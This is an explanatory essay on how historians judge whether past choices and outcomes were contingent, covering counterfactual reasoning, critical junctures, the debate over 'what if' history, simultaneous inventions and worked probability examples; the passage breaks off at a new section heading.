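# How to judge whether a historical choice was contingent

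## What it means to call a choice contingent

Historians and political scientists call a past decision contingent when it could have gone differently. The term covers two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the people who decided could realistically have chosen otherwise, given what they knew and wanted. The second is that a different choice would probably have led to a different result.

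Suppose a town committee of five must choose between the old market and a disused railway yard as the site for a new library. Two members favour the market, two favour the yard, and the chairwoman votes for the market, where the town then builds the library. Her vote was a contingent choice if she came to the meeting undecided, but not if she had won her seat on a promise to the market traders that she would never have broken. Whether the library's location was a contingent outcome depends instead on whether the yard was fit to build on. It may have been so contaminated that the council would have moved the project to the market within a year, whatever the committee voted.

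| | The yard was sound | The yard was contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| **The chairwoman was undecided** | Contingent choice, contingent outcome. She could have voted for the yard, and the library would stand there. | Contingent choice, no contingent outcome. She could have voted for the yard, and the library would still stand in the market. |
| **Her promise bound her** | No contingent choice, but a contingent outcome. A vote for the yard would have moved the library, but she would never have cast it. | Neither. She would not have voted for the yard, and her vote would not have moved the library. |

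A free choice that changed nothing is easy to misread, because the open debate and one-vote margin suggest that a great deal was at stake. A reporter in the room could have correctly written that the vote might have gone either way, but the library's location would have been the same. In the case where her promise was binding and the yard was sound, the location did depend on her vote, but her vote was never in doubt. The contingent event was the earlier election, in which she made the promise and might have lost.

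"Could have chosen otherwise" also needs a limit, since almost anything is possible in some sense. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a dissertation on how historians explain scientific change, counts an event as historically possible when it is consistent with what we know about the time and place. Julius Caesar wearing a watch is logically and physically possible, but we can rule it out from what we know about ancient Rome. Similarly, nothing prevented the chairwoman from raising her hand for the yard, but someone who knew her situation, including her promise, would have ruled it out.

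### Counterfactuals and backup causes

A claim that an outcome was contingent rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024) defines a historical counterfactual as a conditional statement whose "if" part refers to some change in the past. In "if the chairwoman had voted for the yard, the town would have built the library there", the "if" part is the antecedent and the rest is the consequent. The choice was contingent if the antecedent could realistically have come true, and the outcome was contingent if the consequent would probably have followed.

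An outcome is overdetermined when other causes would have brought it about even without the choice. Philosophers of causation distinguish two ways this can happen, and Hitchcock (2007) lists them as separate problem cases in *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason*. His simple example of a cause, an assassin who kills a victim by poisoning his coffee, can be extended to show both. Suppose a second assassin adds another lethal dose to the same cup. Both poisons act, and either would have been enough. Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination. Suppose instead that the second assassin waits outside with a rifle, sees the victim collapse and goes home. This is a case of preemption, because the poison alone killed the victim and did so before the second assassin could shoot. The second assassin is a backup cause, meaning he would have produced the same death had the poison failed.

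In both stories the victim dies even if the first assassin stays at home, so his death is not contingent on the first assassin's choice. The evidence differs, though. A chemist can find traces of both doses in a cup, but a backup cause that never operated may leave only an intention or, like the contaminated soil under the railway yard, a fact that nobody had reason to look up.

Preemption also shows that contingency and causation are different. The coffee killed the victim, although he would have died anyway. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals in 1973, and doubts about its treatment of preemption later led him to revise it fairly radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. A historian who finds that an outcome would have come about anyway can still say that the choice caused it. The committee's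 vote put the library in the market, even though the contaminated yard would have led to the same outcome.

### Why contingent does not mean random

Yemima Ben-Menahem, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defined the idea more exactly in *Historical contingency* (1997). On her account, an outcome is contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the degree that it is insensitive to them. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom, while a marble released on the ridge of a roof rolls down one side or the other depending on a nudge too small to see. Gravity acts on both marbles, and each resting place has a complete set of causes, but only the resting place of the marble on the roof is contingent.

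Ben-Menahem sees it as a merit of this account that it separates causality from necessity and chance from contingency. Bouterse uses bundles of timelines to explain why these differ. When timelines that begin close together diverge, a slight early difference grows into a large one, and the end state is contingent. When timelines converge, many different beginnings lead to much the same end. Both patterns can occur in a deterministic world, where each state of affairs permits only one later state, and in a world with real chance, where a timeline may fork at random and its branches may still rejoin. For example, the library committee might toss a coin to decide who speaks first, and the library could still end up in the same place whichever way the coin landed.

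His historical example is the attempt on the life of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Knowing that an attempt took place does not tell us whether the archduke lived or died, because such a coarse description fits many slightly different situations. A determinist can therefore say, without contradiction, that the archduke could have survived and that the First World War might then not have happened. Another determinist can reply that war would also have come in the similar situations in which he survived. Harley (2013), in *History lessons*, uses the origin of the same war to argue that historical outcomes can be robust across different starting conditions. The two determinists disagree about Europe in 1914 and the other pressures towards war, and no general view about determinism will settle that disagreement.

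The account also sets aside the problem of free will while keeping the idea that human action makes a difference. But an outcome can be sensitive to a choice whether or not the person could have chosen otherwise. To address the choice itself, we can apply the same measure to it. Would the chairwoman have voted for the yard if she had read a different report that morning, or sat beside a different colleague? If such small differences would have changed her vote, the choice was contingent in the sense a historian needs. Many scholars use the word more loosely; *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects passages that tie it to chance, unpredictability or free agency.

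### Critical junctures

These distinctions matter a great deal in the study of critical junctures, which are short periods when choices have unusually large and lasting effects. Many political scientists who study institutions see them as stable for long stretches between such periods. Once actors have chosen, path dependence sets in, meaning that each further step makes it harder to return to the earlier options.

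In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) objected that their colleagues used the term "critical juncture" casually, and they made contingency its defining feature. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which actors' choices are much more likely to affect a given outcome than they are before or afterwards. The period must be short compared with what follows, so a decade may count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. Each juncture is also specific to an institution, so a crisis may be critical for a country's party system and leave its form of government unchanged. A period still qualifies if actors seriously considered a reform and then rejected it, because a juncture does not have to end in change.

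To compare junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures. The *probability jump* is the rise in the outcome's probability, from its lowest point just before or during the juncture, divided by 1 − ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability afterwards. The divisor equals 1 when the outcome has become certain and grows as *p* falls, so the same rise counts for more if it leaves the outcome closer to certain. *Temporal leverage* is the logarithm of the ratio between how long the effect lasted and how long the juncture lasted. They use the logarithm so that remote events do not score highly merely for being remote. On these measures, decisions that raised a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 years before the event can be more critical than decisions that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95 in the final hours. The probability jumps are about 0.33 and 0.05. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make explicit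 the assumptions already present in rival accounts, and do not expect historians to calculate such scores.

Their main example applies both questions to January 1933, the month before Hitler became German chancellor. The historian Henry Ashby Turner identified barely a dozen people whose decisions mattered that month. He asked whether they were free to decide or whether powerful interests were steering them, and concluded from the documents that they followed their own inclinations. He then asked whether other decisions would have led elsewhere. He thought they could plausibly have produced a lasting military regime, because the army could control public order, much of it was hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. But he also held that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then. If he was right, the twelve-year Nazi dictatorship was contingent on the choices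 of that month, but the absence of full democracy was not.

An indispensable step can still fall short of a critical juncture, as an example from European law shows. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which set up the European Economic Community, let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, the governments did not foresee its effects, and the negotiators might easily have left it out. Article 177 then gave the Court a steady flow of cases and allies among national judges, which helped turn a set of treaties into something close to a constitution. In 1963 and 1964 the Court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national law. The later legal order needed both doctrines. Yet Capoccia and Kelemen rank these rulings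 well below Article 177, because the Court had a constant motive to extend its reach and plenty of cases in which to do it. If the Court had not established the doctrines in those years, it might well have done so later.

### How much the past had already settled

Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, describes a division among political scientists over whether contingency is part of the definition of a critical juncture. Some treat open choice as what makes a juncture critical, while others see junctures as the product of structural constraints and earlier conditions. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, for instance, leave contingency out of their definition and stress "critical antecedents", earlier conditions that strongly shape the juncture itself.

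This dispute is partly about words, because Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture excludes any turning point that earlier conditions had fully settled, however large its effects. The rest is about facts, and there the objection has force. A crisis can feel open to everyone in it even though older conditions have already removed most of the options, as Turner thought they had removed democracy by January 1933. A researcher who assumes that junctures are contingent may never look for those conditions. Dunning advises choosing methods that can reveal either contingency or determinism, and assuming neither at the outset.

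A more radical objection would rule out talk of degrees. The political scientist James Mahoney has argued that once an event is over, its real probability is either 1 or 0, because it either happened or did not. In his view, fractions describe only what somebody could have estimated beforehand. Dunning replies that people routinely and sensibly reason about how likely a single past event was. Commanders who look back on a successful mission want to know whether it was safe or whether they were lucky. If we assume that every outcome was inevitable, we can't discover that a particular outcome was. Dunning's argument is stronger. The probability of an event is trivially 1 for someone who already knows that it happened, so the useful figure is the probability given the situation just before the choice.

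The same reasoning limits claims about a choice's long-run effects. Dunning takes up a point from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson about paths that supposedly lock in after a juncture. If a case has a 0.8 chance of staying on the path at each of three independent steps, its chance of staying on it through all three is only about 0.5, and at 0.7 per step it is about 0.3. Self-reinforcing processes may escape this decay, but someone has to show that the process in question is self-reinforcing.

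### Contingency as a matter of degree

The contingency of an outcome is therefore best stated as a comparison between two probabilities: the probability of the outcome under the actual choice, and its probability under the alternative. Suppose that, after a vote for the market, the chance of finding the library there ten years later is 0.9, since money can always run out. Suppose that after a vote for the yard the chance is 0.3, because a soil survey might still have driven the project back. The vote made a difference of 0.6. The outcome counts as contingent, since under the other vote the library would probably not stand in the market, though some of the result would have survived the change. If the council already suspects contamination, the figures might be 0.9 and 0.85, and the vote mattered very little. (A related quantity, the probability of necessity, is the chance that the outcome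 would not have occurred without the choice, given that both did occur.)

Each such figure applies to one choice and one outcome. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013), which concerns the history of science, describes contingency as a family of distinct concepts that differ in what is contingent and what it is contingent on. The question "How contingent was the library?" can't be answered until someone specifies which vote and which result they mean.

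We also still need to ask how likely the chooser was to choose differently. If the chairwoman was equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a library in the market was 0.6 before the meeting, halfway between 0.9 and 0.3, and her vote for the market raised it by 0.3. If she was 90% certain to vote for the market, the chance was 0.84 before the meeting and her vote raised it by only 0.06. In both cases, the chance of a library in the market differs by 0.6 between her two possible votes. A small rise in probability at the moment of decision can therefore mean either that the choice hardly mattered, or that it mattered a great deal but was nearly certain to go the way it did.

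## Whether historians may ask what would have happened

Every claim that an outcome was contingent rests on a counterfactual, but several eminent historians have held that counterfactuals have no place in history. If they are right, historians can still ask which options people had, but not where the other options would have led. Few writers on either side hold an absolute position when they discuss actual cases, so the practical question is when historians can reasonably ask what would have happened.

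### The case against

The best-known dismissal comes from E. H. Carr, a British historian of the Soviet Union. In *What Is History?* (1961), based on his Cambridge lectures, Carr complained that critics attacked him for describing the Russian revolution as if it had been bound to happen. They wanted him to consider what would have followed if the tsarist minister Stolypin had had time to finish his land reform, or if the Mensheviks had led the revolution instead of the Bolsheviks. Carr replied that one can always play "a parlour game with the might-have-beens of history", but that it has nothing to do with history. He noted that a talk on whether the Wars of the Roses were inevitable would sound like a joke. In his view, people ask the question about 1917 because they suffered from the result or still fear it, and because they remember when all the options were open.

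The philosopher Michael Oakeshott objected to asking what would have happened. *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quotes his view that the historian's question is "solely what the evidence obliges us to conclude did take place". This rule also counts against removing an event from its setting, because the sources show an event together with its surroundings, and no source shows the same surroundings without the event.

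Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, made a much longer case in *Altered Pasts* (2014). He was writing against a fashion for "what if" stories, more of which had appeared in the English-speaking world in the previous two decades than in all earlier centuries together, according to The Irish Times' *A strange sense of history*. Evans argues that historians work by rules of evidence, and that an imagined past offers little or no evidence to apply them to. He also thinks the genre exaggerates the power of individuals. In one essay from a 1979 collection, Benjamin Franklin calms the American colonists and prevents their revolution. Evans complained that such stories let single politicians overturn massive historical forces. Rosenfeld notes in a review, *Whither 'What If' History?* (2014), that Evans also faults counterfactual histories for promoting political agendas. Rosenfeld finds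 Evans's critique perceptive but flawed.

### Naming a cause

The German sociologist Max Weber explained in 1905 why historians can't give up asking what would have happened. Reiss (2009), in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, quotes his account of how a historian attributes an effect to a cause. The historian imagines one or a few of the actual conditions changed, and asks whether to expect the same effect or a different one. To answer, the historian breaks the situation into components and fits each to an "empirical rule", a generalisation from experience about what such things lead to. On this account, an accurate chronology is not yet an explanation, because it doesn't show which events mattered.

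Carr's own examples support Weber. In one, Jones drinks too much at a party, drives a car with defective brakes round a blind corner, and kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Carr accepts the drink, the brakes and the corner as real causes, because they explain other accidents too, and dismisses Robinson's wish for cigarettes. But anyone who blames the brakes assumes that Jones might have stopped in time with good ones. Carr also grants that accidents such as Lenin's early death modified the course of history, which implies that it would otherwise have run differently. He is really proposing that historians select causes from which they can generalise. That may suit a historian looking for lessons, but not one studying contingency, because it would discard the accidents before anyone had assessed them.

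Sunstein points out that Evans relies on counterfactuals too. Evans answers the suggestion that Britain should have stayed out of the world wars by saying that Germany would probably have attacked Britain anyway, and with better chances. He also holds that German democracy was essentially doomed by the early 1930s, but that a military dictatorship might have come to power instead of Hitler's. Turner's verdict on January 1933 is similar. Evans makes a counterfactual claim even when he remarks that historians like to pile up causes until an event is overdetermined.

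Evans replies that historians seldom call a cause necessary and prefer to say "probably". Sunstein rightly finds this insufficient, because calling a cause probably necessary is still a claim about what would probably have happened without it.

### Evidence about something that did not happen

Weber's argument shows that historians use counterfactuals but not that they can answer them well, and Evans's complaint about evidence still needs a reply.

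The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow has argued that factual and counterfactual arguments differ in degree, not in kind. Virmajoki (2024) develops the point in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*. Historians cannot observe the past, so they infer events from sources and causes from events, and they need generalisations about human behaviour for both. A counterfactual requires further inferences, but many strong inferences can be more reliable together than a few weak ones. Virmajoki's example is the British astronomer Arthur Eddington, who in 1919 organised an expedition to photograph a solar eclipse and confirmed Einstein's prediction that gravity bends starlight. Eddington was a Quaker who wanted to reconcile British and German science when many of his colleagues wanted to exclude the Germans. We have better grounds for saying that nobody would have made the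 observation that year without him than for any account of what happened to the Roanoke colony, an English settlement in North America that disappeared in the late sixteenth century.

The Munich crisis of 1938 better illustrates such evidence. Yuen Foong Khong, whose study Reiss examines, asked what would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler over his demand for the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. During the talks, the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, threatened to leave if Hitler meant to destroy Czechoslovakia, and Hitler backed down and denied it. Khong took this as a sign that Hitler responded to tough talk. Some German officers also opposed Hitler and might have overthrown him. Khong did not claim to know whether Hitler would have retreated, fallen to a coup or gone to war a year early. He argued that even an early war would have been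 no worse than what happened, partly because Czechoslovakia would still have been intact and on the Allied side.

This argument rests on evidence, so critics can challenge it on the evidence. Hitler lost nothing by his denial and occupied the rest of the country within months, so the denial is weak evidence that he yielded to pressure. The argument depends more on the military comparison between 1938 and 1939, which historians can study with their usual methods.

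Sometimes there is too little evidence to say what would have happened. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein considered how the Soviet Union would have responded if the United States had attacked its missile bases in Cuba in 1962. The Soviets might have responded differently to an air strike that killed several hundred of their soldiers than to an invasion that caused tens of thousands of Soviet casualties. Their response would also have depended on how America's allies reacted and on how strongly others in the Soviet leadership pressed for retaliation. Lebow and Stein concluded that nobody can know what it would have been. Evans's objection holds in this case, and Lebow, one of the leading defenders of counterfactuals, agrees with him.

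Niall Ferguson, whose collection *Virtual History* (1997) was a main target of Evans's book, proposed that historians should keep close to the sources by considering only alternatives that contemporaries demonstrably considered. This rule meets Oakeshott's own standard, since the minutes of a meeting can oblige us to conclude that a cabinet discussed an option. Virmajoki objects that people often misjudge what is possible. In the late nineteenth century, few physicists thought a fundamental change in their subject was plausible, though one soon occurred.

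Both have a point. The rule suits contingent choices, since people can rarely choose an option nobody has thought of. It is too narrow for accidents and discoveries, which can happen without anyone considering them beforehand. It also doesn't help historians judge how a choice would have turned out, since the library committee may have discussed the railway yard at length without knowing that its soil was contaminated.

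### Changing one event and leaving its setting alone

The objection about setting is harder to answer. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister in 1938, believed firmly in appeasement, so a historian who imagines him confronting Hitler has to explain why he would have done so. Khong avoided the problem by imagining another prime minister. Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill all favoured a harder line, and any of them might conceivably have held the office. But Reiss notes that a different prime minister could have changed British rearmament as well as the policy at Munich. Chamberlain was partly responsible for Britain's slow rearmament. Under Churchill the country would probably have been better armed, and that could have affected the war whatever Britain's policy at Munich.

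Virmajoki answers by treating the antecedent as an imagined intervention, an idea he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. An intervention changes one thing and affects the outcome only through that thing. For example, when air pressure drops, a barometer's reading falls and a storm follows, but pushing the needle down with a finger would not cause a storm. Pushing the needle is the proper test of whether the reading causes storms, even if nobody was likely to do it. In the same way, a historian who wants to know what Eddington's observation changed can imagine clouds over the eclipse, without having to imagine Eddington with a different character.

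The historian must also say exactly what happens instead of the real event. Virmajoki compares the vaguer question "What if this had not happened?" to sucking an event out of history with a "metaphysical vacuum cleaner" and waiting to see what fills the gap.

Interventions answer the objection for contingent outcomes. We can suppose that Chamberlain had stood firm, with the same army and cabinet, and ask what that would have changed. This doesn't show that he could have stood firm. His choice, like that of the chairwoman bound by her promise, was hardly in doubt, and his becoming prime minister was the more contingent event. Virmajoki accepts that plausibility matters when we judge contingency. Once we know which changes would have altered an outcome, we ask how plausible they were. So an implausible antecedent can help us measure the effects of a choice, but we need a plausible one to show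 that the choice was open.

Some changes are too large for either purpose. Sunstein's example is a Nazi Germany with cell phones, a world that would differ so much from the real one that we may be unable to say anything about it. The objection holds in such a case because the setting can't stay as it was.

### Causes and difference-makers

Reiss raises a different doubt, about whether this reasoning finds causes even when it succeeds. In his view, historians who follow Weber's method identify difference-makers, meaning events without which the outcome would not have happened. An event can be a difference-maker without being a cause in the philosopher's sense, or the reverse.

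The Greek naval victory over the Persians at Salamis in 480 BC is an example of a cause that might have made no difference to the outcome. The historian Victor Davis Hanson argues that without the Athenian leader Themistocles, the Greeks would have lost the battle and then the war, and Persian rule would have stifled Western culture early in its development. Reiss asks us to suppose that the defeated Athenians would instead have escaped to Sicily and flourished there. In that case, Salamis would still have caused the rise of the West, just as the poisoned coffee caused the victim's death, but the West would have risen even if the Greeks had lost.

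The Munich case can also produce the opposite error. Suppose that British military weakness encouraged Hitler and that diplomacy had no effect on him. If we remove appeasement by imagining Churchill as prime minister, Britain is also better armed, and Hitler may hold back. Appeasement then looks like a cause of his aggression, although we assumed it was not.

Reiss does not conclude that historians should change their method. When they ask how significant a person was, or whether a policy worked, they want to know what difference the person or policy made. Questions about contingency are, by definition, also about what made a difference. Hanson's argument counts against the view that Western values were bound to triumph, but only if Greek survival depended on Themistocles. But the Munich example shows that a historian can credit the difference to the wrong choice.

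### Short counterfactuals and long narratives

Maar (2014), in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, distinguishes the claim that B would not have happened without A from the bolder claim that C would have happened instead. Evans's main target is the bolder kind. Giselle Byrnes made a claim of this kind about what would have become of New Zealand without the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Maori chiefs signed in 1840. She compared four possibilities and judged it most likely that Britain would have held a few areas and Maori the rest. Maar thinks that counterfactuals belong in history because they help historians weigh causes. They may also prompt new ideas, but historians could reach those by other means.

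To show contingency, a historian needs only the first kind of claim. They have to rule out other routes to B, but they don't have to decide what would have happened instead.

Evans mostly criticizes the bolder claims, especially those that cover decades, because they skip too many of the steps that follow the first change. He is much friendlier to the economist Robert Fogel, who built a statistical model of the American economy without railways and found that they had made only a modest difference. Evans denies that Fogel was asking a "what if" question, because he constructed no alternative timeline. Virmajoki and Sunstein both count Fogel's study as a counterfactual, and by the usual definition it is one. So if Evans accepts Fogel's method, he accepts short counterfactuals used to judge how much a cause mattered.

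Ferguson's account of 1914 shows why the later steps of a long counterfactual narrative are hard to support. He suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war, Germany would have had more modest aims and won, and that the Continent might have come to resemble today's European Union while Britain kept more of its overseas power. Historians can look for evidence about German war aims, and Evans says there is no evidence that they would have been more modest. The later steps depend on decades of decisions by people in circumstances that never arose. Evans adds that such narratives ignore accidents that might have changed the course of events. Virmajoki answers that this objection presupposes that contingency matters, which only counterfactuals can show. But he concedes that following a long chain of events would take an enormous number of generalisations, and that even then outside events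 could break it.

Counterfactuals can make great men seem less important as easily as more important, provided that the historian checks what would have constrained them. Sunstein imagines a President Al Gore who persuades the Senate to ratify a climate treaty in 2005, but then points out that the Senate would probably have refused without China and other developing countries, which were unenthusiastic.

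Political wishes behind a claim are a reason to check it more carefully, but they don't refute it. Carr himself wrote, about theories of chance in history, that "to uncover the sources of a belief is not to dispose of it". Evans (2014), reviewing Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives! A World Without World War I*, recalls a lunch with the archduke's grandson, who believed that his grandfather's survival would have prevented the war and saved the Habsburg monarchy. The grandson had an obvious stake in the answer, but he gave as his reason that the archduke firmly opposed the war party in Vienna, which a historian can check against the records.

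The objections are therefore much weaker when a historian names a specific alternative, changes little else, and claims only what the evidence and well-supported generalisations can support. They hold when the alternative would change its whole setting, when the answer depends on reactions that nobody can reconstruct, or when the account relies on a series of unsupported steps. Turner's question about January 1933 was reasonable by this standard because it involved about a dozen people, a single month and a regime that followed at once. The question about Stolypin's land reform is much harder to answer, since a completed reform would have altered Russian life for years before the revolution it is supposed to have prevented.

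## Stating the outcome: whether it happened, when, and in what form

A historian who has named an exact alternative must also name an exact outcome, because a choice can matter a great deal under one description of what followed and hardly at all under another. For example, Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) that Bell's company then fought Western Union, the telegraph company that owned the rights to Gray's invention. The dispute cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879.

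If Bell had given up in 1875, the telephone would almost certainly have existed anyway, since Gray was working on one. The date is harder to estimate. Bell's own device did not yet work when he filed for his patent, and Potter was unsure whether Gray had seriously tried to build a telephone or had only described one, so Gray might have needed months or years. The form could have differed most. Western Union might have held the main patent, and telephone service might have developed as a branch of the telegraph business.

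If Bell only brought the telephone forward, his work shows contingency of timing, meaning that it changed when something happened but not whether it happened. (The same question arises about the language model GPT-3, which other groups replicated, and about California's AI safety bill SB 1047, whose veto came a year before the state adopted a narrower law, SB 53.)

Describing an outcome more broadly makes it look harder to avoid. The telephone exists in every possible history in which Bell's company controls it, so the telephone's existence must be at least as likely as the company's control of it. A historian can therefore make almost anything seem inevitable by describing it vaguely, or contingent by describing it in enough detail. Historians can guard against this by choosing the description before looking at the evidence, based on why the question matters.

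### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

The usual evidence that inventions would have existed without their inventors comes from "multiples", discoveries that two or more people made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Kelly's *Convergence* (2010) reports that they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

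Someone can accept the claim that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place and still think the electric motor was a lucky accident. The claim implies only that the electric railway was inevitable once the motor existed.

In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. He also noticed that scholars had been rediscovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he described discoveries as virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. The second condition is easy to forget, but an idea may be within reach for decades while nobody is looking for it.

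In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Stanford patent scholar Mark Lemley (2011) wrote that surveys of hundreds of important technologies show that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He argued that this is to be expected because inventors respond to the same demand, build on the same earlier steps, and face the same laws of physics, which allow only some designs to work. A sudden fall in the price of a component, such as a battery, also lets many inventors try the same thing at once. He added that inventions with a single inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment.

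A list of multiples, inventions that several people made independently, cannot show that almost all inventions are multiples. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists are not surveys of all ideas, so they show only that several people can have the same idea. Ogburn and Thomas left out inventions that only one person made, and no list can include inventions that nobody made.

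However, not all the missing cases support contingency. People who could have made a discovery usually stop trying once they hear that someone else has made it. An invention with one recorded inventor may therefore have had several other people who would have invented it if the first had not, but who left little trace.

Periods when scientific communities lost contact show more clearly what each would have found alone. Clancy describes work by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran on mathematics during the Cold War. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields in which American mathematicians did much less. After the two sides resumed contact, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer, and Soviet mathematicians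 had done a lot of work on such problems. So one community could go decades without making a discovery that another was able to make. But the separation was incomplete, and it is not clear that renewed contact changed the quality of American mathematics much. The most important results may have crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

### How often it happens, and what counts as the same invention

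To estimate how common multiples are, a researcher has to start with a set of ideas chosen for some other reason and count the multiples among them. Clancy collected several attempts at this for science and patents. Potter counted the multiples among about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, which he took from a Wikipedia timeline.

| What the researchers examined | What they counted | Share |
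|---|---|---|
| Research projects in a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | Someone else got there first | About 2.5%, by Clancy's estimate |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams worked independently on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | The patent office ruled on rival claims to substantively the same invention | 0.02% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | More than one success or near success | 72 of 190, or 38% |
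| The same major inventions | Any of these, or a serious attempt or workable description by someone else | 105 of 190, or 55% |

Importance explains part of the gap between the first three rows and the last two, because well-known problems attract more people. Among proteins, the group with the most submissions received almost 50 times as many as the median group. Clancy shows that if the chance of someone else making a discovery is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is fairly secure but the positions of its branches are not, and that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

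Potter suspects that even those ideas are fairly safe, because his list includes some of them, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence, but it is even weaker than he says, because a list of historic inventions can't include any that everyone missed, and those that many people attempted were more likely to be made early enough to be included.

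The rest of the gap comes from how strictly each researcher defines "the same". Potter counted a description of an idea if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. The transistor is a multiple by this rule, because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs filed its patent. But Lilienfeld probably never built his device, and it almost certainly wouldn't have worked with the materials of the time. His patent is good evidence that someone else would have thought of the transistor, but poor evidence that anyone else would have had a working one in 1948.

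IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that Lemley treats simultaneous inventors as interchangeable when they had not invented the same thing. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) disputes his facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. The first objection is right about the form of the inventions, but it does little to weaken the claim that they would have existed anyway. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types of steam turbine in 1882 and 1884. This is good evidence that the world would have had steam turbines without Parsons, but not that it would have had his type.

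### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power would probably have been developed in any case, but its form may have been contingent. Most reactors need a coolant to carry away heat and a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Britain and France developed reactors cooled by gas and moderated by graphite, and Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Because so many countries had their own programmes, probably no single decision about reactor design determined whether nuclear power existed.

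Light water reactors had taken over the world market by the end of 1975. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled designs had seemed likely to dominate, according to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, name the Canadian design as the only surviving potential competitor. Britain and France had spent 15 years trying to make gas and graphite the world standard, but the last such plant was sold in 1967.

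*Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors to increasing returns. When each unit built makes the next one cheaper or better, an early lead can grow until competitors cannot catch up, even if their designs would have been superior with equal investment. The US Navy had chosen light-water reactors for its submarines and invested heavily in developing them, so they had a large head start when a civilian market appeared. On this account, gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors could have become dominant if the Navy had chosen differently.

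The failure of the British and French effort does not settle whether Cowan was right, because we would expect rivals to fail whether light water had an unbeatable lead or was the better product. His argument depends on the judgement that light water was technically inferior, and on the evidence that its lead came from the Navy's needs rather than its merits for generating power. If that judgement is wrong, the Navy's choice might have affected only how quickly light water won.

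### How long the delay would have been

A historian who knows how many other teams were working on an invention can roughly estimate how long it would have been delayed without the first team. Suppose that four other teams remain, each with a constant success rate of 0.1 a year, so that a single team would take ten years on average. If the teams are independent, their rates add up to 0.4 a year, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years. The chance that none has succeeded after *t* years is e^(−0.4*t*), which for five years is e^(−2), or about 14%.

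The same formula gives a 67% chance that, without the first team, the invention would still not have existed after one year, and about a 2% chance after ten. So the outcome "the invention existed a year later" was contingent on that team, but "the invention existed ten years later" was not.

The calculation can be badly wrong when the teams depend on one another. Thomas Hancock apparently began work on vulcanised rubber only after he had obtained and analysed a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so he might not have started without Goodyear, even though he looks like an independent inventor. If the four teams owed most of their progress to the first team's results, removing that team might cut each of their rates to 0.02. The expected delay would then be 12.5 years, and the chance of waiting more than five years would be 67%. Removing a competitor may also slow the others if, as Lemley suggests,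 inventors work faster when they fear losing a patent to a rival.

Teams may also share an obstacle. Suppose all four need the same material, there is a one-in-four chance that it is unobtainable, and nothing else changes. The chance of waiting more than five years rises from 14% to 35%, and there is a one-in-four chance that the invention is never made. Adding a fifth team that needs the same material would barely help.

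Some kinds of dependence shorten the delay instead, because people who left the subject after hearing of the first team's success would have stayed if that team had not succeeded. The rates may also change over time. Clancy notes that a missed discovery may become easier as knowledge around it grows, or less likely as researchers move on to other subjects.

### The share of an arrangement's life

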